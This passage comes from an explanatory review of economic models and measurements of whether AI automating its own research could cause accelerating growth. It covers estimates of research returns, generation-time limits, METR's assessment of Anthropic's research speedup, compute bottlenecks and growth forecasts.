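The threshold falls as machines take over more of production, from one half when they do half the work to one tenth when they do 90 per cent. Trammell and Korinek therefore suggest that automating production may matter more than automating research, although public discussion of self-improving AI is mostly about research. Their argument applies to the economy as a whole. A company that improves its software on a fixed stock of chips gets no help from automated factories, so its self-improvement depends on the returns to software research.

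In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) base their case for explosive growth largely on automating labour throughout the economy. In standard growth theory, doubling both workers and machines more than doubles output, because the extra workers also have ideas. If economies could use their output to buy AI workers, each doubling of workers and machines would come sooner than the last.

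Almost any positive returns to research are enough for this argument, unless production also needs something that nobody can make more of. Suppose land and other fixed resources account for 10 per cent of production. Doubling everything else then raises output by 87 per cent, so technology has to improve by about 7 per cent for output to double. With r at one third, doubling research effort eventually improves technology by 26 per cent, far more than the 7 per cent needed.

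Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and considered most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that growth about ten times as fast as today's is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that the evidence does not justify high confidence. The mathematics of their case is hard to dispute. Its weak point is the starting assumption that machines can do nearly all physical and mental work, and Moll and Imas doubt that automation will spread that far soon.

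In what they call a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill apply similar reasoning to three loops in AI development. AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or control robots that build more chip factories. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, they roughly estimate that the software loop has a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, chip design 65 per cent and chip production 80 per cent. Chip production is highest because doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, even without a better design. The software loop could still move fastest because building new factories doesn't delay it.

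### Estimates for AI software

To estimate r for AI software, Eth and Davidson collected these measurements of efficiency.

| Field | What became cheaper | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2017 | Running the system | 15 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Training | 16 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | Training | 9 months |
| Translation | Training | 4 to 6 months |
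| The board game Go | Training | 4 months |
| The video game Dota | Training | 25 days |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Training | 8 months |
| Language models since late 2021 | Running the system | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models. The 8-month figure is probably too slow because it leaves out methods for improving a model after its main training. The 3.6-month figure is probably too fast, since it comes from prices, which cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also reduced. They settle on about six months for both training and running models.

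Estimating r also requires the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, GovAI researcher Karthik Tadepalli uses a figure of about 2.4-fold a year for staff at leading AI companies since late 2022. At that rate, staff numbers double about 1.24 times a year. If efficiency doubles every six months, r is 2 doublings a year divided by 1.24, or about 1.6. A doubling time of 8 months gives an r of 1.2, and 3.6 months gives 2.7. At 14 months, the slow end of the uncertainty range for language models, r is 0.7. These calculations combine growth rates from different years. If staff numbers grew more slowly before 2022, the older efficiency figures imply a higher r.

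Tadepalli lists Eth and Davidson's range for r as 1 to 4. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill report that Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 reasonable after allowing for the limited computing power available for experiments. The allowance is necessary because, as the number of researchers grew, they also had more chips to experiment on every year, so some of the progress credited to them came from the chips. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, r is lower when only research labour increases than when data and computing power increase too. In a software loop with a fixed stock of chips, only the labour increases.

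Other estimates vary just as much. The first two in the table come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The third, by Davidson and Houlden, starts from computer vision and adjusts for new capabilities and limited computing power.

| Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
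| Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Automated problem solvers | 3.5 | not given |

Nearly all the central estimates are several times the usual figure for the whole economy, but most of the ranges span 1. More data of the same kind may not narrow the ranges much, because companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. An experiment could separate their effects, for example by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover.

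Measures of efficiency also leave out new abilities. Eth and Davidson think these have mattered more than gains in efficiency, since people value AI mainly for things that earlier systems could not do at all. For example, training language models on human feedback turned programs that continued a text into useful assistants. Counting such advances would raise r, but nobody has a good way to measure them.

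### Linked kinds of research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, extends Jones's theory to a network of research sectors to study what happens when several kinds of research help one another. The paper defines "explosive" growth as growth that accelerates, whatever its rate.

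In their model, automation strengthens growth through two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback runs between research sectors. For example, better chips allow more AI researchers to run, and these researchers then improve software and chips. Economic feedback runs through income, because higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

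In Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's simple version of this condition, growth accelerates if the returns from all the loops add up to more than 1. Suppose that machines do all software research and that r for software is 0.7. Suppose also that r for chips is 5, as in the earlier estimate, but machines do only 5 per cent of chip research. If σ is 1, chip research adds 5 per cent of 5, or 0.25. If each doubling of machine research also raises income enough to buy 5 per cent more chips, that adds another 0.07. The total is 1.02, so growth accelerates, although none of the three loops would be enough alone.

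These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a little automation outside software can matter. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran their own simulation, with a simple version of the model matched to trends in AI progress. In that simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

The date of the singularity depends heavily on how fast software is already improving. The next table uses Jones's equation to calculate the time until the singularity for two starting speeds, in a single loop where λ is 1 and machines do all the research.

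| r | First doubling takes 6 months | First doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 15 years | 62 years |
| 1.2 | 4.6 years | 18 years |
| 2 | 1.7 years | 6.8 years |

A loop that starts at the recent pace of AI software can therefore reach a singularity within six years with a total only moderately above 1. Lowering the total from 1.2 to 1.05 delays the singularity by more than ten years, and a total below 1 produces none. The estimates of r are too uncertain to rule out any of these cases.

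The simulation also assumes that machines do all software research, including choosing which questions to study. Even if people still did some essential tasks at first, the result would still hold if machines took over those tasks fast enough, but the history of automation gives little reason to expect such speed outside software.

Much of the gap between this result and Jones and Tonetti's slow path probably comes from treating software as a separate field with its own, much higher returns. That choice is reasonable for predicting AI progress, but for predicting income, how better AI affects the rest of the economy matters as much as the software loop.

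### Generation time and singularities

In the equations behind these results, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can do any research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows that whether a singularity is mathematically possible depends on this delay.

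The table compares two loops. In the first, each generation of AI takes six months and raises the level by the square of its current value, which is extremely fast improvement. In the second, each generation raises the level by only 1 but takes half as long as the one before.

| Generations completed | Fixed generation time: months | Level | Shrinking generation time: months | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
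| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 42 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 1,806 | 11.25 | 5 |
| 5 | 30 | 3,263,442 | 11.6 | 6 |

The first loop passes 3 million after two and a half years but never has a singularity, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. If its improvements fed back continuously under the same rule, it would reach infinity after six months, by which time the actual loop has only doubled. The second loop improves far less per generation but has a singularity, because infinitely many generations fit into twelve months.

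Ord proves that a singularity requires the level to be able to rise without limit and generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If generations take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, generation time shrinks towards zero, but too slowly. Ten generations take 2.9 years and a thousand take 7.5, and the total keeps growing without limit. When generation times fall too slowly, even very large improvements in each generation can't produce a singularity.

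Growth can thus accelerate for ever without a singularity. Ord gives an example that works even with continuous feedback,

dA/dt = A · ln A

In this case, each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the total grows, because they learn from one another. The number of digits in A then grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A will be 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. With continuous feedback, only a narrow range of equations behaves like this, and a small change in the returns can move a path out of that range. But if each generation takes at least some minimum time, no accelerating path has a singularity.

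Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Some loops in AI development take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips. Designing a better way to train a model takes months. Rewriting the software that guides a model's work can take seconds, but he expects that loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same.

Eth and Davidson had already considered training time as an obstacle. They argue that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient, so each new generation could take less time. Ord agrees that generation time could fall, but expects it to reach a limit. AI developers may also prefer not to shorten training. Eth and Davidson observe that developers are usually more excited by a better model at the same cost than by one that matches the current model at a lower cost. If they use their efficiency gains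 to train larger models, training takes as long as before.

How much this matters depends on how far generation time can fall. In the row of the singularity table with r at 1.2 and a first doubling in six months, efficiency rises 64-fold in 2.3 years, and the next doubling takes three months. If a generation takes at least three months and can no more than double efficiency, growth stops accelerating at that point and stays at sixteenfold a year. By the date when the equation without this limit reaches infinity, efficiency has risen about 37,000-fold, which is finite but which most people would still call an explosion.

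Ord finds a similar sequence plausible, in which automation first shortens generation time and growth accelerates. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth would become steady again at a much higher rate, and it would later slow as AI approaches some upper limit.

His result also makes the six-year figure of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues hard to interpret. Their model may describe the early acceleration well, but the date of the singularity comes from the part of the path where instant feedback is least realistic. Likewise, an estimate of r above 1 is only limited evidence about how a loop will end, because it describes only the range over which r was measured. Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times, which would show how close those times are to a minimum.

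### Cheaper AI and better AI

Most of these models assume that enough less able researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Making an AI system cheaper to run allows more copies of it to work on research, but this may not help if none of them can do what Radford did.

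His model therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything back, as in Aghion, Jones and Jones. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, so there is less of it for each. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other. With σ below 1, the two conditions are

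efficiency growth / growth in research effort > 1

rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort) > 1

Tadepalli estimates the first ratio at 1.07. At that value, doubling the total research effort to date makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace. If the ratio were about 6 per cent lower, it would be at the threshold.

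The second ratio is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software and the rest to computing power. He calculates from the lengths of METR's own tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. With σ at 0.61, the second ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold.

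The comparison suggests that efficiency is more likely than capability to stop the loop. Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80 per cent of the draws, and both ratios were above 1 in 49 per cent. He warns against reading the last figure as a probability of acceleration, because he chose the ranges partly himself and the data are poor.

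Uncertainty about efficiency gains affects the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. In the fifth of cases with the slowest gains, the loop never accelerated, while in the fastest fifth it accelerated 85 per cent of the time. One source for the efficiency estimate puts the gain at 3.2-fold a year, based on the price of running models with the same score on a science test. Another finds only a 2.6-fold gain over the eleven years to 2023 from improvements that work equally well in models of any size. Price data can't resolve this disagreement, because the declines vary widely and don't isolate efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* puts the fall in the price of reaching a fixed level of ability at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, and part of that fall came from cheaper hardware.

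The estimate for capability may be less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that long research tasks differ from short ones only in length and that the pattern in METR's 96 tasks continues for projects far longer than any of them. Ord points out that a system that stopped making mistakes on the kinds of work in the test could have an infinite task length by this measure and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. If research depends on those abilities, the human share of the work will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli calculates, and capability could become the obstacle.

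The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential obstacles to acceleration. Including it would probably make acceleration less likely, but correcting another omission would probably make it more likely. If AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, the only effect in the model is a lower cost for the same task. A system with much better judgement might make discoveries that no number of cheaper copies could, which is closer to what Good had in mind.

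## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies have so far made progress much as countries did, by increasing research effort, but their effort has grown far faster. American research effort rose 23-fold in about seventy years. At the recent pace of hiring by leading AI companies, the same rise would take three to five years.

The table shows how fast the main inputs have grown. The first four figures come from Cunningham and colleagues. The last row gives METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and its figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that this length now doubles about every four months, down from seven.

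| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Total computing power of the world's AI chips | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power used to train notable models | 4- to 5-fold |
| Staff of leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3-fold |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | 8-fold, up from 3.3-fold |

Like the rising share of Americans in research, this growth can't last. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would need almost 300 million people after ten years. If machines don't take over the work, progress should eventually slow.

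Whether progress has sped up depends partly on the scale used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. At the growth rates in the table, better algorithms add about 7 points a year and extra computing power about 10. The index therefore rises in a straight line, as the ratings of chess programs did, while its inputs grow exponentially. By contrast, the length of tasks AI can complete grows exponentially over the same period.

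These figures also suggest that more than half of the measured progress came from extra computing power. If computing power stopped growing, the index would at first rise by about 7 points a year instead of 17. Its rise would probably slow further after that, because researchers also need chips for their experiments.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which came from reasoning models, systems that work through a problem in steps before answering. One new technique can produce such a change without any self-improvement. Results can also differ within a single measure, depending on the success rate used. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Anthropic's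 Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for tasks it completes half the time, but roughly on trend for tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time.

### The core loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop itself. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. With people and chips held fixed, this loop produces self-sustaining acceleration if the product of three elasticities is above 1:

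returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

To see why, suppose efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The third elasticity gives the resulting rise in capability, the second gives the increase in research effort that follows, and the first gives the further rise in efficiency that this effort eventually produces. If that further rise is more than 1 per cent, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

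The first elasticity is again r, but research effort now includes computing power as well as researchers. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, and staff and the computing power available for experiments have grown at roughly the same rate. That puts r at about 1, three times the usual estimate for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the computing power that companies use to run AI systems as researchers, because they think its share of spending is still small. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

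The third elasticity comes from the index, which rises by about 0.065 points when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. With r at 1, the loop reaches the threshold if each extra point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole about 15 per cent more productive. The threshold doesn't depend on the index being a good scale. If Epoch AI made each point half as large, the same efficiency gain would add twice as many points, but each point would only have to raise research productivity by about half as much.

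Almost no direct evidence exists about the second elasticity, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which makes the product of the three elasticities about 0.56. The product would have reached the threshold if AI had made research roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

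The result also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The highest estimate collected, a tenfold gain each year, would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already exceed. But tenfold gains in efficiency should have raised the index by about 15 points a year, or 25 with the extra computing power, and the index took more than a year to rise by 16. If efficiency grows that fast, each gain must add less to capability than the calculation assumes. Adjusting for this raises the threshold back to at least 11 per cent.

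A more serious problem is that 9 per cent is an average. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 3 per cent and each of the last eight by 15 per cent, productivity would still have risen about fourfold, but the loop would now be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising. In a note published by METR, two of them call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

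### Naam's estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He links his chart of the loop's strength to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their figures imply that the loop needs to be less than twice as strong.

Two adjustments that Cunningham and colleagues consider reasonable are enough to produce this gap. The first is to lower the fourfold estimate, which they think is very likely too high. The second is to count people as only one input to research, because companies also spend heavily on computing power. In one study they cite, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If people account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by only about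 60 per cent. The table applies these adjustments to the 16-point rise.

| Gain in people's productivity | People's share of research effort | Strength of the loop | Times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | all of it | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2-fold | all of it | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | a third | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 2-fold | a third | 0.09 | 11 |

The last two rows roughly match Naam's range, so 9 per cent is better read as an upper estimate for the whole period. The adjustments don't remove the problem with averages, though, and Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

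Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites OpenAI data showing AI automating only short pieces of research, and notes that Naam saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating. Patel, by contrast, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI models went very quickly from failing at simple sums to solving research problems. He thinks both fields still have many easy gains that can be found through persistence.

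### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests the model on the kind of work for which Patel's comparison is most convincing. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

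Cunningham and colleagues would call this a narrow capability. Broad capabilities could lag because the work is harder to check and may require data that is hard to get. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics while making slow progress in less tidy fields. But the gap might also close suddenly. A system working only to improve its benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

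Even narrow acceleration may be temporary. AI is likely to help with some algorithms more than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only the first. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 per cent, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times cheaper would still leave training only 1.98 times as efficient. Progress speeds up at first, then stalls until AI can also improve the second process.

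Low limits on possible improvement have a similar effect. If the code that controls a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving that code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. Gains should be smaller in designing new kinds of model, because researchers have to train a model to test its design. Part of any acceleration measured so far may therefore come from the improvements that were easiest for AI to make.

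### Anthropic's own measures

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose what to measure and publish.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80 per cent, May 2026 |
| Code added per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26 per cent | 76 per cent six months later, May 2026 |
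| Claude's next step in research better than the person's | 51 per cent, November 2025 | 64 per cent, April 2026 |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1 per cent, February 2026 | 26 per cent, August 2026 |

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued that if other work strictly limited what engineers could do, faster coding could at most double the amount of code they produced, assuming they had spent half their time coding. An eightfold rise therefore means either that other work is a looser bottleneck than this or that much of the new code is less valuable. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions Kwa uses to estimate how much faster researchers have become.

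The test of research decisions puts researchers at a disadvantage, because Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the answers. The results show that Claude's judgement is improving, but they don't show that it is better than a researcher's on ordinary days.

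In September 2026, Anthropic published the figure for research that Claude leads, based on ratings by its own models. People still supervise this work. In an experiment from April, AI agents designed their own tests of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

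The fourfold gain in productivity is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that the answers were weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Experiments can underestimate how much AI speeds up work. METR (2026) tried to measure how much faster software developers work with AI, but some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound.

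Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives METR's account of a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

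### METR's assessment

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

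METR's estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

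The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Garfinkel and Christiano had the same problem of telling a single jump from sustained acceleration in the Industrial Revolution, but here a few more months of data can help settle the question.

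METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. If so, algorithms and data must have improved much faster. They supplied about two fifths of the index's rise in the earlier breakdown, so their contribution would have had to roughly triple for the total to rise 1.9 times as fast. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but says this figure is very uncertain.

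Hyperdimensional reports that some critics attribute Anthropic's progress to its spending on computing power, which they see growing even faster than capabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because companies also use chips to run experiments and AI systems that do research. In an essay that Noahpinion summarises, Luis Garicano and Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of progress costs more. Faster progress that depends on faster spending is not self-sustaining in the sense that matters here.

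METR's finding is therefore clearer evidence that growth is accelerating than that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Research effort was rising throughout the period, and even in Jones's equation a sudden increase in effort temporarily speeds up progress. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

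The newest staff estimates are much higher. In October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At the 15 per cent threshold, productivity doubles with every five points on Anthropic's index. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August risk report, treats 1.5 points on the index as about a month of progress, so five points would take a little over three months. Taken literally, the new estimates would put the loop close to the threshold. But they come from informal polls on the office messaging system, and METR considers them very weak evidence. If people account for only a third of research effort, the loop would still be far below the threshold.

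According to the same reports, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. This is limited evidence about generation time, which Ord wants companies to publish. A generation may still take longer than a month or two, because the training runs may have overlapped and each model may not have helped design the next.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that revealing what drives the speedup could help other companies accelerate too. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

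Companies and reviewers now disagree mainly about whether Anthropic has already crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold for AI research. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

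### Computing power as a bottleneck

Additional AI systems doing research would still have to share the chips available for experiments. Experiments already use far more computing power than the final training of models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training.

In the earlier formula for weak links, the effect of adding researchers depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Suppose that researchers account for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest. If σ is 0.5, unlimited researchers would raise research effort by only 50%. If σ is above 1, adding researchers could raise it without limit.

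Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in a 2025 paper, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, using changes in the price of researchers relative to computing power. The more companies increase their chips per researcher when researchers become more expensive, the better substitutes the two are. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data are poor, and it is unclear whether experiments have to become larger as the models do. If they do, a company may not be able to run more of the experiments that matter, even if its stock of chips grows rapidly.

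Training may be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that recent algorithms have brought larger gains in large models than in small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only up to a limit set by the available computing power. A company that stopped adding chips would then soon stop improving its models, however many good algorithms its AI researchers found. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for different algorithms.

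Data could also hold back the loop. Transformer describes how AI can write many mathematics problems, keep the answers that pass a check and use them to train the next model. This works less well when answers are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues add that some gains from data, such as those from filtering out bad text, can happen only once, whereas AI might keep designing new practice tasks.

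The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to randomly vary how many people and how much computing power research teams get. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the number of AI researchers instead of human ones, which is also closer to the question that matters for the loop. Or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected little from either alone but a lot from both, that would suggest a bottleneck. A survey would be the easiest to run, but it would rely on the same guesswork that makes the staff productivity figures hard to trust.

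## What forecasters and markets expect

Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters have estimated how fast the economy will grow as AI improves. Their estimates show how informed people weigh the evidence about the AI research loop, but they don't measure the loop itself.

### Forecasts from almost nothing to 30 per cent

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected forecasts published since early 2023. The table shows seven of them, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a University of Pennsylvania research group), the International Monetary Fund, the OECD, Goldman Sachs, the economists Korinek and Suh, and Epoch AI.

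| Forecast | Effect on yearly growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | adds 0.07 points | AI changes 4.6 per cent of tasks in ten years |
| Penn Wharton | adds 0.15 points | firms automate 23 per cent of the tasks AI could do |
| IMF, for Europe | adds 0.2 points | Acemoglu's method with European data |
| OECD, for the US and UK | adds 0.4 to 1.3 points | wider adoption |
| Goldman Sachs | adds 1.5 points | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work |
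| Korinek and Suh | growth of 18 per cent | machines can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI | growth of 30 per cent by 2035 | enormous investment in computing power |

Acemoglu estimates that AI could help with 20 per cent of American tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. AI would save 27 per cent of labour costs on those tasks. Labour is a little over half of all costs, so total costs would fall by about 0.7 per cent over the decade.

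Even if AI halved labour costs on half of all tasks, a much bolder assumption than Acemoglu's, his method implies that it would add only about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, and then the gain would end. The method calculates a one-off saving and leaves out machines that do research. Because the method excludes accelerating growth from the start, Acemoglu's low figure is weak evidence against acceleration.

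Epoch AI's figure has the opposite weakness. It comes from GATE, a model Epoch AI designed to bridge the gap between economists and people who work on AI (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). GATE calculates what an ideal planner would do, and its planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle totalled $448 billion that year, less than a fiftieth as much. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, says he doesn't expect American growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

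Some people in the AI industry expect growth of that order. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that annual growth could reach 30 per cent or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 per cent a year, although three doublings in a decade would require only 23 per cent a year.

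People in the AI industry see the newest systems before anyone else, but they also have a stake in high expectations. Moll and Imas say motivated reasoning may explain these expectations, but they think it more likely that people in the industry extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

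### A survey that separates capability from growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey so far, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants gave numerical forecasts, and the survey took eight hours on average. An earlier Kent Clark Center poll had asked economists only whether AI would affect growth substantially more than the internet had.

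They also asked for forecasts under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the rapid scenario, machines do most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. Automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14 per cent. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth in total American output, in per cent. The last column gives each group's median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts.

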